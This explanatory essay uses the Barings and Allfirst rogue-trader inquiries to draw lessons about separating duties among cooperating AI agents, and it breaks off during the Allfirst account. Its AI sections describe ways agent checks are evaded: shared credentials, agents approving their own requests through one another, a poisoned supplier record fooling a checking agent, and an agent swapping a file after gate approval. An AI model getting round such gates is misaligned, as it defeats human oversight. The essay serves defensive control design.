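# Lessons from rogue trader cases for separating duties among cooperating AI agents

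## What segregation of duties is, in a bank and in a team of AI agents

Segregation of duties means splitting a task so that nobody who can start a transaction can also approve, record and check it. Banks rely heavily on this old accounting control in their trading rooms, where one employee can commit the bank to a very large sum in a few seconds. A rogue trader is an employee who has permission to trade, takes positions beyond the permitted limits, and hides them from the employer. Exceeding a limit is easy, but a trader who wants to hide the excess for months or years has to get past colleagues whose job is to find it.

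Between 1995 and 2022, traders managed this at Barings, Allfirst, National Australia Bank, Société Générale, UBS and Macquarie, and investigators later documented how. Those records can also help companies that have begun to give work to teams of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as files, accounts and programs. A common way to make such a team safer is to have one agent check another. Whether that check gives the protection a bank expects from its back office depends on who holds which permissions and where the checker gets its information. The records of the trading cases are unusually detailed on both points.

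### The life of a trade

Banks divide the people involved in a trade into three groups. The front office trades, the middle office monitors the traders' risk and results, and the back office confirms, settles and records the trades. The Federal Reserve's *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* (1998), the US central bank's handbook for its bank examiners, describes the work step by step. Some of the equipment it mentions is dated, such as handwritten tickets and telex machines, but the sequence of steps still applies.

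A futures contract is an agreement, traded on an exchange, to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Suppose a bank's trader buys 200 contracts on a share index, and each contract gains or loses €10 for every point the index moves. If the index falls 50 points, the bank loses 200 × €10 × 50, or €100,000.

The trader first checks that the trade is within the limits, then places the order on a screen or over a recorded telephone line. The trade binds the bank at once. A time stamp on the order lets someone else compare the price with the market price at that minute. A large difference may mean that the trader is doing the other side a favour, or that the trade never happened.

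The trader then books the trade by entering the date, time, instrument, amount, price and counterparty (the other party to the trade) on a ticket or input screen, and the back office verifies the entry. After that, the Federal Reserve says the trader should have no further role except to check their daily positions, and any periodic reports, against what the back office has produced separately.

The back office then confirms the trade by asking the other party directly whether it exists and on what terms. For a futures contract, the confirmation is a statement from the broker or the clearing house, the institution that stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade to both. When two banks deal with each other directly, each sends the other a written confirmation, and it matters a great deal who receives it. The manual describes a fraud that shows why. A trader agrees a deal, posts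 the outgoing confirmation, and destroys both the bank's copies and the incoming confirmation. The bank now has a position that nobody else in it knows about. When the trader wants to close the position, he writes a ticket for the old deal and submits it together with the deal that cancels it, so the books show nothing outstanding. If the incoming confirmation goes to an independent department instead, the scheme fails on the first day. Confirmation also catches fictitious trades, which a trader enters in the bank's systems although no outside party agreed to them, because an honest counterparty will not confirm a trade it never made.

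Next, the bank pays margin, a deposit that the clearing house holds against each position and increases when the position loses value. In the example, the margin call after the 50-point fall would be €100,000. The clearing house calculates this from its own record of the position and the exchange's closing price, without any input from the trader. If the bank's books show 200 contracts but the call is for €1 million, the bank actually holds about 2,000. The Federal Reserve treats the margin call as secondary assurance of the value of exchange-traded positions, and it wants traders to have no control over margin payments.

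Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same thing, kept by different parties, and explaining every difference. Someone who did not enter the trades compares the bank's general ledger with the trader's position sheet and with the broker's statement. An unbooked trade appears on the broker's statement but not in the ledger, while a fictitious trade appears in the ledger but not on the statement.

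Finally, control staff revalue every position with prices from outside the trading desk and produce the official profit figure. Traders keep their own running estimate, but management should not rely on it. Revaluation exposes hidden losses. It can also expose suspicious gains, because a desk that is supposed to take little risk should not be making very large profits. The Federal Reserve asks examiners to check whether reports are detailed enough to relate profits to the risks behind them.

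### A fraud should need two people

Under segregation of duties, a fraud should need at least two people, because an accomplice is hard to recruit and may talk. A trader who holds 2,000 contracts but records only 200 on the ticket must rely on other employees to miss the broker's statement, pay a margin call ten times too large, and accept an explanation for the gap when they reconcile the records. The Federal Reserve says that people who execute trades should not sign confirmations, reconcile records, clear transactions or release margin payments.

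Dual control, which bankers also call maker-checker or four eyes, is easily confused with segregation of duties but is a narrower rule: one party proposes an action and another approves it. Even extensive dual control does little if approvers see only what the proposer chose to show, because the second signature then adds hardly any information. Confirmations and margin calls are more useful than an extra signature inside the bank because their information comes from outside it.

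Computer scientists took up the same idea in the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems. One was separation of privilege, which they credited to Roger Needham. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys. When the keys are held separately, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command.

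In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied the principle to business computing. They argued that military security concentrated on who may read secrets, while companies worry more about who may change their books. They wanted staff to alter important data only through approved programs that keep the accounts consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does, and they wanted different people to handle different parts of a transaction. In a purchase, one employee places the order, another records the arrival of the goods and another authorises the payment. Consistent data is not enough, because books can balance and still describe goods that never came. Dividing the steps helps ensure that the records match what actually arrived. Security specialists met that October to discuss the paper at a workshop, whose proceedings are available as NIST's *Report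 of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains the principle in its present official form. Control AC-5 covers "separation of duties", the usual name in computing for segregation of duties. Under this control, an organisation writes down which duties it must keep apart and sets people's access permissions to match. The aim is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", meaning by one person acting alone. The staff who grant access should not also run the audit, because a person with both powers could grant improper access and then erase the record of it. NIST also tells organisations to look across all their systems, because two permissions that are harmless in separate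 systems may together let one person make a payment and adjust the ledger.

### How a team of AI agents divides a task

AC-5 is written in terms of individuals and roles. NIST has started to adapt the catalogue to AI. As of October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists teams of agents among the proposed uses, but the outline open for discussion since January deals with predictive AI. *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a multi-agent system as several agents that act together towards complex goals with limited human supervision. For now, a company that builds such a system has to adapt AC-5 largely on its own.

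Suppose an employee asks a team of AI agents to pay the week's supplier invoices. The orchestrator, the agent that divides a task among other agents and collects their results, has one worker read the invoices in the company's inbox, a second match them with purchase orders, and a third draft the payments. A checking agent, which reviews what another agent did or proposes to do, examines the draft. A person in the finance department, the human approver, reads a summary and releases the money. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that Microsoft gives its cloud customers similar advice for financial services, which is to have one agent prepare transactions and another validate them.

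Two features of the software, neither shown on a chart of who does what, can make this arrangement work differently from the front and back offices it resembles.

One is the credentials, the passwords and keys through which agents reach other systems. If every agent uses the same bank account login, and that login can both draft and release payments, then the drafting agent can release them too, whatever its instructions are. The bank's log will show only the shared login, not which agent used it. Saltzer and Schroeder used "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorisations and which is therefore the unit of accountability, so five agents sharing one login are one principal. Jing relays a related warning from an industry analysis that agents can end up approving their own requests by routing them through one another.

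The other is the context, the text that an agent works from: its instructions, the documents it has opened, and the messages from other agents. Suppose a fraudster emails an invoice in a real supplier's name with a new bank account number. The inbox agent updates the supplier's record. The matching agent finds the right name and amount. The checking agent finds that the payment matches the supplier's record, because the record now holds the fraudster's account number. The human approver sees a dozen payments, all marked as checked, but nobody has asked the supplier. This is like a bank's back office confirming trades by asking the trader. To confirm the new account number independently, someone could call the supplier on a phone number from an older file that the inbox agent could not edit.

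Writing the division of duties into the agents' instructions does not help much. Jing tested this by telling three language models from different families to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then asking each to rule on 150 proposed actions five times. Overall, the models let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the bare request "please execute this" as approval and let through all of the dangerous operations. Even with the models' randomness set to zero, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time.

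Jing's alternative puts the division outside the model. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards. The gate is ordinary software with a 17-rule policy file, and the agent being controlled cannot write to the gate, the rules or the log. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% with no controls to 7.7% with all of them. Part of this reduction depended on the sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. Without it, the rate was 30.8%. The full system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

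In an early version, the gate approved a description of the action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else, much as a trader might alter a ticket after the back office had checked it. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file, and later made each approval valid only once. The figures come from one researcher's own test cases and don't cover collusion between agents. They support keeping the gate out of the agent's reach, but they don't show how far one agent can be trusted to check another.

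### Where the division gives way

The six trading cases test three weak points in such a division.

Traders often knew where the gaps in the checks were. Every check has a timetable and a tolerance, and people who deal with it daily learn both. According to the Federal Reserve's manual, if a confirmation differs from the bank's record by a small amount, the back office may pass a copy to the trader to resolve, since the trader probably talks to the counterparty every day. This saves time, but the trader also learns how large a difference the bank treats as small. An agent could learn as much in seconds if it can read the checking agent's instructions.

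A check is also weak when it relies on records that the checked party can write. The manual lists heavy dependence on traders' input as a common fault in revaluation. Control staff who take their prices from the trading desk are checking the trader's figures against the trader's own prices. The supplier's record in the payments example has the same defect, and so does a log of completed work written by the agent that did the work.

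Supervisors' trust is harder to design around. A bank can require its staff to report every large discrepancy to a senior manager, but the manager still has to decide whether to believe the trader's explanation. A profitable trader with a quick answer is easy to believe. Similarly, a finance employee who has released forty batches of payments without a problem has little reason to check the next one.

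### What the inquiries can establish

Banks rarely volunteer an account of how their controls failed, so most of what outsiders know comes from inquiries into losses too large to hide. These inquiries are good evidence because the investigators could see inside the firm. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) is the earliest inquiry report on the six cases. The British government announced that inquiry the day after administrators took over the bank, as the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) recounts, and asked it to establish what had happened and draw lessons. According to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, several managers admitted in evidence to being confused about their own responsibilities or about who was in charge of the Singapore office, which an organisation chart would not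 have shown. Hansard (1995) records the finance minister telling Parliament that he was publishing the report without deletions. In later cases investigators also had e-mails and system logs, so they could compare what people said in interviews with what they had written and done at the time.

The bodies that ran the inquiries had interests of their own. The British inquiry into Barings was run by the Board of Banking Supervision, which advised the Bank of England, Barings' supervisor. Before the report was published, The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* predicted that it would go fairly easy on the Bank, although Barings executives had criticised the Bank sharply in evidence. Singapore's authorities ran a separate inquiry, which gives some check on the British one. But even a second inquiry starts only after a fraud has come to light, usually with a large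 loss. If a trader hid a bad position, traded out of it and stopped, there is no report to read. The record is therefore good evidence of how particular controls failed and how the traders were finally caught, but it gives almost no idea of how often such frauds succeed.

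## Barings, 1995: one man traded and kept the books

Nick Leeson had worked in the back offices of Coutts and Morgan Stanley, according to City A.M.'s *On this day*, before he joined the settlements department of Barings Securities, part of Britain's oldest merchant banking group, in 1989. In 1992 Barings set up a futures business in Singapore and sent him to run it. As general manager and head trader of Baring Futures Singapore, he traded on the exchange and also managed the settlement staff who recorded the trades, paid for them and reported them to London.

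This arrangement looked more ordinary in 1992 than it does now. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a later High Court case against the company's auditors, explains that the company at first only carried out orders for other Barings companies and their clients. The judge found that one person usually ran both offices at small Singapore brokers, and that this added very little to the risk of unauthorised trading. But in 1993 Leeson also began trading for the company itself, and Barings left him in charge of both offices.

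Leeson's permitted trade, which Barings called switching, was supposed to carry little risk. Futures on the Nikkei 225, a Japanese share index, traded both in Osaka and on the Singapore exchange, SIMEX. When the two prices differed, he could buy the cheaper contract, sell the more expensive one, and reverse both trades once the gap closed. As long as he bought and sold equal amounts, a rise or fall in the index made almost no difference to the bank. He was also allowed to do this with Japanese government bond futures and to execute clients' orders. He never had permission to sell options, according to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that quotes the Board of Banking Supervision's report at length.

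People who do settlement work learn what checkers ask for. A controller looks at the month-end balance, and an auditor wants a letter from the other party and perhaps a bank statement. Leeson later supplied false versions of all three. In Singapore, the back-office staff were best placed to question him, but they reported directly to him (Zawya, 2006).

### Account 88888

Brokers keep error accounts for trades that they cannot reconcile immediately, such as a buy order that a clerk has entered as a sell. Normally a compliance officer investigates each trade, and senior staff receive a report. Account 88888 dates from July 1992. The Singapore company's own system listed it as an error account, while the exchange's system listed it as a client account of Barings in London. On or around 8 July, Leeson asked a systems consultant to remove the account from the daily reports that Singapore sent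 to London electronically. It stayed out of those reports until the bank collapsed, but it remained in another daily transmission, the margin file.

Leeson has given an innocent explanation of how the fraud began. In an interview reported by Hellier, he said that one Friday in September 1992 he found that an inexperienced colleague had lost about £20,000 by selling 20 futures contracts in error. He put the loss in account 88888, which had gone out of use when London decided to handle errors itself. The dates don't fit this story well, because he had arranged for the account to be removed from London's reports about two months earlier. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, summarising the Board's findings in Hansard (1995), said that the concealment began almost as soon as Leeson took the job.

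The account soon held much more than errors. Leeson used it to place large bets on share prices and interest rates, nearly all of which lost money, and to make his switching look profitable. For the switching, he relied on cross trades, in which one member of the exchange is both buyer and seller because it matches orders from two of its customers. SIMEX allowed these at the market price if the member had first called out the price three times and nobody else had taken it. Leeson crossed trades between 88888 and the accounts of other Barings companies. Each of those companies was an internal counterparty, meaning a unit of the same group on the other side of a trade.

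After the cross trade, Leeson told the settlement staff to split it into several smaller trades and change the prices. On 26 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 16,276 Nikkei contracts from the main switching account. The price on the exchange floor was 18,210, but the average price in the company's books was 18,378. Each contract was worth ¥500 per index point, so the change moved 16,276 × 168 × ¥500, or about ¥1.37 billion (some $14 million), from the secret account to the switching account. London saw the profit in the switching account but not the equal loss in 88888. A trader with no power over the settlement staff could have made the same cross trade but could not have changed its price afterwards.

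Leeson also had to make the account look empty whenever someone might examine it. At the end of September 1992 he had Barings in London send him a payment. It arrived on 1 October, but he booked it to 88888 as if it had come a day earlier. From February 1993 he had staff make false entries at the end of most months to cancel the balance, then reverse them the next day. He also sold options. The premiums, received upfront, reduced the deficit in the account, but the options exposed the bank to larger losses later if the Nikkei moved sharply.

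Several employees took part in this without being accomplices in the usual sense. Leeson could give them instructions, so he did not have to persuade them. The Singapore office printed two copies of each customer statement, and staff had standing instructions from Leeson to shred the office copy for account 88888 and give him the other. The brokers who executed the large cross trades said they had only followed his orders. Floor traders knew that much of the profitable arbitrage was fictitious, according to documents from the investigation for Barings' administrators, cited in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995).

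Leeson's losses reached £23 million by the end of 1993 and £208 million by the end of 1994. His options would pay off if the Nikkei stayed roughly between 19,000 and 20,000, but an earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995, and the index fell by 1,000 points on 23 January. He bought huge numbers of futures, possibly hoping to push the market back up, and by 22 February account 88888 held more than 60,000 Nikkei contracts. The loss stood at £827 million on 27 February, and the Reserve Bank of Australia puts the total at £927 million, including the cost of closing the positions. The group's recorded capital was about £350 million, so the bank might have survived the loss at the end of 1994.

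### Why the margin payments should have exposed him

Leeson could invent trades and balances, but he had to deposit real money with SIMEX. At first he used margin from the Singapore company's customers, since the company had to collect more from them than it had to deposit with the exchange. He also reduced the deposit by offsetting the positions in account 88888 against opposite positions in a Barings Japan account, although the exchange's calculation should have treated the two accounts separately. By early 1994 this was no longer enough, and he began asking London for US dollars without linking the requests to particular customers.

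London could have checked these requests. Singapore sent a daily feed of client positions, which the London settlements office used to calculate how much margin the clients owed. Leeson requested more than that. Staff assumed that the difference paid for positions belonging to Baring Securities Japan, but outside banks and other parts of the group were already funding those. Gleeson (1995), in *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months*, quotes the administrators' investigators as finding "no complete reconciliation" of the money sent with either client positions or house positions (the bank's own). The table compares the investigators' figures for the unmatched money with the Board's figures for Leeson's results, as given in *Not Just One Man*.

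| Period | Profit reported | Actual result | Total hidden loss at end of period | Unmatched cash at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8m | −£21m | £23m | £22m |
| 1994 | £28.5m | −£185m | £208m | £120m |
| 1995, to late February | £18.6m | −£619m | £827m | £306m |

The near match at the end of 1993 may be partly chance, since Leeson was also using customers' money and option premiums. Still, a £22 million gap that nobody could explain was a good reason to look further, and it existed fourteen months before the collapse.

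The direction of the payments was suspicious too. In late February 1995 London believed that the bank had sold 30,112 Nikkei contracts on SIMEX and held matching purchases in Osaka. A seller gains when the index falls, so for every 100 points the Nikkei lost, the Singapore position would have earned about ¥1.5 billion, with a matching loss due in Osaka. Some funding for Singapore was normal, because both exchanges required deposits and the bond positions required payments too. But on the share index trades, a falling market should have brought money into Singapore. Leeson was asking for more money because he had actually bought Nikkei contracts there.

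Instead, the payments accelerated. London and Tokyo had sent Singapore $354 million by the end of 1994. They sent another $835 million in the first two months of 1995, bringing the total to about $1.2 billion (£760 million), more than twice the group's capital.

Staff in London noticed that something was wrong with the requests for margin. From November 1994 the Singapore office usually asked for a round sum in dollars, split equally between clients' positions and the bank's own. Two unrelated sets of positions would almost never need the same margin on the same day, and the Board thought it impossible that they would on most days. David Hughes, a manager in the treasury department, recalled the reaction as "this cannot be right". Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, distrusted the figures but blamed poor bookkeeping. In February 1995 Tony Railton, a senior settlements clerk, found that a clerk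 in Singapore knew the total required each day and made up the two parts to fit it.

Managers also generally believed, wrongly, that these payments were loans to clients who had not yet paid their margin. If they had been right, Barings would have lent clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million. Yet the credit committee never formally reviewed the loans, and nobody established who the borrowers were. The Singapore company had only one outside client of its own, the Tokyo office of Banque Nationale de Paris. The others were existing clients of Barings' London and Tokyo operations.

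A Bank of England limit might have slowed the flow of money. Banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before taking on an exposure above 25% of their capital. In 1993 it gave Barings an informal concession, and it took almost two years to reimpose the limit. The Board criticised the delay but could not determine whether it had contributed to the collapse.

The High Court later held that by the end of April 1994 the Singapore auditors' earlier negligence was no longer an effective cause of the losses, because Barings Securities in London was by then enabling the fraud itself. The London firm kept making dollar payments that it should have investigated.

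### What became of the warnings

In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors called Leeson's control of the front and back offices "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the SIMEX and bank reconciliations. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would stop doing all this immediately, but Leeson never gave up any of these duties. The auditors also asked for an experienced person to run the back office, and managers replied that there was not enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager.

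According to the Singapore inspectors, an early draft of the audit had made a still more useful proposal, that someone reconcile SIMEX's margin calls with the money other Barings companies were sending. Leeson called this unnecessary and cumbersome, a senior manager agreed, and the auditors dropped it. They were reassured by the mistaken belief that the companies sending the money did their own reconciliations.

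Hawes and others kept returning to the problem. In October 1994 Hawes travelled to Singapore to question Leeson, who arranged at the last minute to be in London. Late that year two of London's senior derivatives managers complained that they were not getting detailed answers about the Singapore accounts. A report they received around the new year satisfied them about the cost of funding, but Hawes pointed out that the client loans still needed reconciling. Barings gave that job to Jones and Leeson. London had asked an executive to move to Singapore and supervise the back office, but the executive declined.

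Separately, the exchange, SIMEX, contacted the Singapore company on 5 January 1995 about a margin shortfall of roughly $100 million and named the account, 88888. *Barings was warned twice about disaster two warnings of disaster* (Eisenhammer, 1995) describes the letter that SIMEX's head of audit and compliance wrote to Jones on 11 January. He complained that nobody could explain the shortfall while Leeson was away, and he suspected that Barings was financing a customer's margin, which the exchange's rules prohibited. The letter put the account's initial margin requirement at more than $342 million. Anyone who asked which customer owned such a large position would have found that there was no customer. Jones let Leeson draft the reply, and the operational heads in London did not get a copy of SIMEX's letter.

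The outside auditors were a further safeguard. Deloitte & Touche's Singapore firm audited the company for 1992 and 1993. The High Court found it negligent for accepting the backdated payment of 1 October 1992 without further investigation, and for missing an imbalance in the 1993 accounts which showed that the company was trading for itself. But the judge also thought the auditors were entitled to assume that an account with a zero balance had no open positions, an assumption Leeson exploited with his month-end entries. The judge reduced the damages by 50% to 80%, depending on the period, because of Barings' own failings.

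Coopers & Lybrand audited the 1994 accounts and described the Singapore controls as satisfactory. The Chancellor told Parliament that this was hard to reconcile with the lack of segregation of duties there. In January 1995 the same auditors found a discrepancy of ¥7.8 billion, about $80 million. Leeson said that an American firm, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, owed the money. He gave the auditors a forged confirmation of the debt, then false evidence that it had been paid into a Citibank account. One forged fax bore the header "Nick and Lisa" because he had sent it from his home machine. A settlements manager in London offered to ask Spear, Leeds & Kellogg directly, which would have shown that the debt did not exist, but her colleagues told her not to. On 8 and 13 February, senior managers heard in committee that the discrepancy was an "operational error".

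Reported profits made all these explanations easier to accept. London believed that Leeson had made the bank $46 million in 1994, when he had lost $296 million, and his managers proposed a bonus of $720,000. The Board said that such high profits from supposedly riskless trading should have prompted a close investigation. Senior managers did not know that most of the reported switching profit came from bonds, not the Nikkei. It was also unclear who was supposed to ask about the profits. The two senior managers in Singapore did not feel operationally responsible for Leeson. One manager in London thought that a colleague in Tokyo supervised Leeson's daily trading, while the colleague thought that London did.

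### February 1995

The reconciliation that Leeson had avoided for months exposed him. Barings sent Railton to Singapore early in 1995 to improve the information reaching London, and by 17 February he had found a difference of ¥14 billion, about $140 million, between the cash that the Singapore office had received and the funds it held. Leeson kept postponing a meeting about it. When he met Railton and Jones on 23 February, he left almost at once and fled the country.

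Railton and Hawes went through the records that night with James Bax, the head of the Singapore office, and identified account 88888 within about 90 minutes. On 24 February the chairman, Peter Baring, told the Bank of England that Barings faced ruin. Barings went into administration two days later, and the Dutch group ING bought it for £1.

### Two readings of the blame

The Board of Banking Supervision attributed the losses to Leeson's unauthorised and concealed trading, and blamed serious control failures and managerial confusion for the delay in noticing it. It could not establish his motives or whether he had acted alone. He declined to cooperate, and legal obstacles kept the Board from seeing some of the Singapore documents.

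Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, the Price Waterhouse partners whom Singapore's finance ministry appointed as inspectors, judged the managers more harshly. Reuters (1995) quotes the ministry's statement on their report, which described "institutional incompetence" and "a total failure of internal controls". *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*, in The Independent, reports that the inspectors also accused Bax and Peter Norris, the investment bank's chief executive, of trying to conceal the significance of the missing ¥7.8 billion and to discourage independent investigation. Both men denied it, but the inspectors did not believe them. They thought managers could have remained ignorant of account 88888 only by persistently shutting themselves off from the truth. They concluded that Barings could probably have saved itself until February 1995, because its losses at the end of January were only a quarter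 of the eventual total.

The inspectors' most damaging evidence was the margin file. London had received details of the margin calls on all of Singapore's trades every day for the operation's three years, according to WatersTechnology's *Report Reveals Baring's Contac System Delivered Details Of Leeson's Trades*. The British inquiry agreed that London had some information about the account, and the Chancellor told Parliament that nobody had analysed it. The two inquiries therefore differed mainly over what the managers' inaction showed about their state of mind.

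The Singapore inspectors were no more neutral than the Board, which had ties to the Bank of England. They criticised both the Bank and SIMEX in their report but did not discuss the role of Singapore's own central bank. The accusation of a cover-up also mainly concerns the last weeks, and it does not explain why London had been paying without checking since early 1994. The simpler explanation for that longer period is that staff had the data, thought the figures were sloppy, and lacked either the authority or the determination to stop the payments.

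We can therefore learn little from Barings about how well segregation of duties withstands a determined trader, because Leeson had no division of duties to defeat in Singapore. The same would be true if one AI agent held several roles under different names. The bank could still have used cash as a signal, which Leeson could distort but not fabricate. This required someone outside his control to compare each request for funds with the exchange's margin calls and the clients' positions, and to have the power to refuse payment until the figures agreed. Barings left the comparison undone for more than a year and then assigned it to Leeson. Société Générale also failed to use the cash signal in 2008.

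## Allfirst, 2002, and National Australia Bank, 2004: checks that relied on the traders

Nick Leeson gave orders to the people who kept his books, but John Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst in Baltimore, and the four currency options traders at National Australia Bank (NAB) had no such power. Both banks had separate staff to confirm, value and record trades, but these staff often worked from information that the traders had supplied. Rusnak lost $691 million before Allfirst found out in February 2002, and NAB put its own loss at A$360 million in January 2004.

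Allfirst was the American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks (AIB). Days after the fraud was discovered, AIB's board hired a law firm and the consultancy Promontory, whose head, Eugene Ludwig, had been a senior US bank regulator. Their report is Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002), which AIB (2002) calls the Ludwig report. The investigators had 30 days and could not compel anyone to talk. They interviewed about 55 current and former employees, but Rusnak refused, and they did not get to speak to the traders he had dealt with at other firms. They called their conclusions preliminary. Their evidence is stronger on what Allfirst's systems recorded than on who knew what. They found no sign that anyone outside Allfirst's treasury had known of the fraud, a finding that suited the boards that had hired them.

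### Assets that cost nothing

Allfirst hired Rusnak in 1993. He told his managers he would profit from price differences between currency options and other currency contracts, but most of his real trades were simple bets that a currency would rise or fall. He bought large amounts of Japanese yen forward, agreeing to buy them at a fixed price on a later date. Around 1997 the yen fell and he lost heavily. He hid the losses with pairs of fictitious options.

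The buyer of a put option pays a premium for the right to sell something at a fixed price. Suppose ¥1 billion is worth $8 million in the market. A put that lets its holder sell those yen for $10 million is worth about $2 million, because the holder could use it immediately and keep the difference. Traders call such an option deep in the money.

Rusnak would enter two trades at the same time, supposedly with the Tokyo or Singapore branch of a large bank. In one, Allfirst sold a put for $2 million, and in the other it paid $2 million for a put with the same fixed price. The premiums cancelled out, so no money had to move. But the put Allfirst had "sold" expired the same day, while the one it had "bought" ran for about a month.

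By the next morning the sold option had lapsed, and Allfirst's obligation under it had disappeared from the books. The bought option stayed on them as an asset worth $2 million, which hid $2 million of real losses. It also looked like a hedge, since a right to sell yen becomes more valuable when the yen falls. When the bought option was about to expire, Rusnak replaced it with a new one. The amounts in this example are invented, but the investigators described this pattern.

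Anyone who understood options could have seen that these trades made no sense. The Asian bank apparently repeatedly let an option worth millions expire unused, and two options that expire a month apart should not have the same price. But Allfirst produced no report of options that expired on the day they began, and its software did not warn supervisors when a valuable option went unused.

The hidden loss was $89.8 million at the end of 1999, $300.8 million a year later and $674 million at the end of 2001. By then more than half of it was debts missing from the books. Managers had told Rusnak to use less of the bank's balance sheet, so from February 2001 he raised $300 million by selling five real one-year options that were deep in the money. These were effectively loans, because the buyers were almost certain to collect when the options expired. Rusnak then entered fictitious trades that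 made it look as if Allfirst had bought the options back.

At Barings, the exchange's daily margin calls gave London a figure that Leeson could not invent. Rusnak had fewer such payments to explain. From 1999 he made most of his real trades through what became prime brokerage accounts, first with Bank of America and later also with Citibank. In a prime brokerage account, a large bank settles a customer's trades and combines them into one running position. Most such accounts require daily collateral, but Rusnak's settled in cash once a month and required nothing in between. He could enter fictitious trades in Allfirst's record of the accounts and reverse them before the settlement date.

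### Why nobody called Tokyo

Allfirst's official policy was to confirm every trade. At first Rusnak forged confirmations from brokers. In September 1998 he largely stopped forging them, apparently because he had persuaded the back-office employee who handled his trades that a pair of options with no net payment did not need confirming. Skipping the confirmations also suited the employee, who would otherwise have had to call Tokyo or Singapore from Baltimore in the middle of the night.

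The employee told the investigators that more senior treasury staff had agreed to the exemption at a meeting in early 2000. The investigators could not get any of the other supposed attendees to confirm this, and the practice had begun well before 2000. Such a clear exemption let a dishonest trader design fictitious trades that would escape the check. Rusnak had only to enter his in offsetting pairs with Asian counterparties. The exemption can seem harmless because no money leaves the bank if there is a mistake in such a pair.

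Internal auditors could have found the gap without knowing anything about options. In 1999 they did not test whether the back office had confirmed any of his trades. In August 2000 they sampled 25 transactions, but only one was a currency option, and it happened to be genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were fictitious. Sampling two of them would have given the auditors a roughly 75% chance of picking at least one fictitious trade, and sampling five would have raised it to more than 95%. Most of their sample was exchange-traded products, for which confirmation was a much smaller problem.

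### Prices by way of the trader's computer

Allfirst's policy also required the back office to revalue positions with prices from sources independent of the traders. Staff had once printed the daily exchange rates from Reuters, a market data service, and checked them by hand. In 2000 an analyst in risk control proposed an automatic spreadsheet. Rusnak insisted that he also needed the rates to track his risk limit, and suggested a feed from one of his own files. As a result, although the front, middle and back offices were separate, they all took their prices from a shared database fed by Rusnak's personal computer, which got the rates from his Reuters terminal.

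A risk assessment analyst learned of this in July 2000. "This is a failed procedure," she wrote in her notes, adding that traders could manipulate the rates. When she asked why the back office did not get its own rates, the risk control analyst replied that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a second data feed. She decided to follow up herself and apparently did not warn senior management. In spring 2001 she and her successor asked Rusnak to email them the spreadsheet. They saw immediately that the cells for the yen and the euro, his two main currencies, were linked to his computer by a route that bypassed Reuters.

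The discovery had little effect. In its quarterly report, the risk assessment department cut its rating for control of market risk from "Good" to "Weak", but the more prominent overall rating fell only to "Acceptable". The back office did not start using a protected download until October 2001, and nobody checked whether Rusnak had used the false links in the meantime. Internal auditors said they were reassured because his rates matched independent ones when the back office made the change. By then, however, he had apparently stopped falsifying them. AIB's trading experts later found that he had manipulated prices until April 2001, at about the time the analysts obtained the spreadsheet.

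Rusnak used the false rates to improve his reported results and stay within his stop-loss, a limit of only $200,000 on how much he could lose in a month before he had to stop trading.

He distorted value at risk (VaR) in other ways. VaR estimates how much a set of positions could lose under bad but plausible conditions. Allfirst's model generated 1,000 hypothetical sets of market rates, calculated the profit or loss under each, and reported the tenth-worst result. Rusnak's VaR limit was $1.55 million. His fictitious options reduced his reported VaR because they appeared to hedge his real bets. He reduced it further with "holdovers", trades he supposedly made after the day's cut-off for normal processing.

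The employee who was supposed to independently check the VaR took the holdovers from a spreadsheet that drew on Rusnak's computer. Rusnak never entered them in the bank's trading system, so she could have exposed them by looking for them among the next day's trades. AIB staff examined 58 trading days and found holdovers on 52. Sometimes Rusnak left the same one in place for three days.

### Bullied clerks and trusting managers

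In spring 1999, some back-office staff complained that they could not confirm trades in the prime brokerage accounts. Rusnak berated them and, according to documents from the time, threatened to have some of them fired. The head of the back office collected emails from several employees about Rusnak's behaviour and took them to the treasurer, David Cronin. Cronin called a meeting and asked everyone to treat each other with respect. He also had Rusnak stop using the accounts for a while. Bob Ray, who ran the trading side of the treasury, agreed to help review every trade and the reasons for it, but the investigators found no evidence that this review took place.

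In about June 2000 the back office asked Rusnak for a missing confirmation. He produced one dated the day of the request rather than the day he had booked the trade. Managers accepted it, although he could easily have made the trade after being asked about it. The back office came to believe that managers favoured traders because traders made the money. The investigators thought such episodes might have led staff to see confirmation as a pointless formality.

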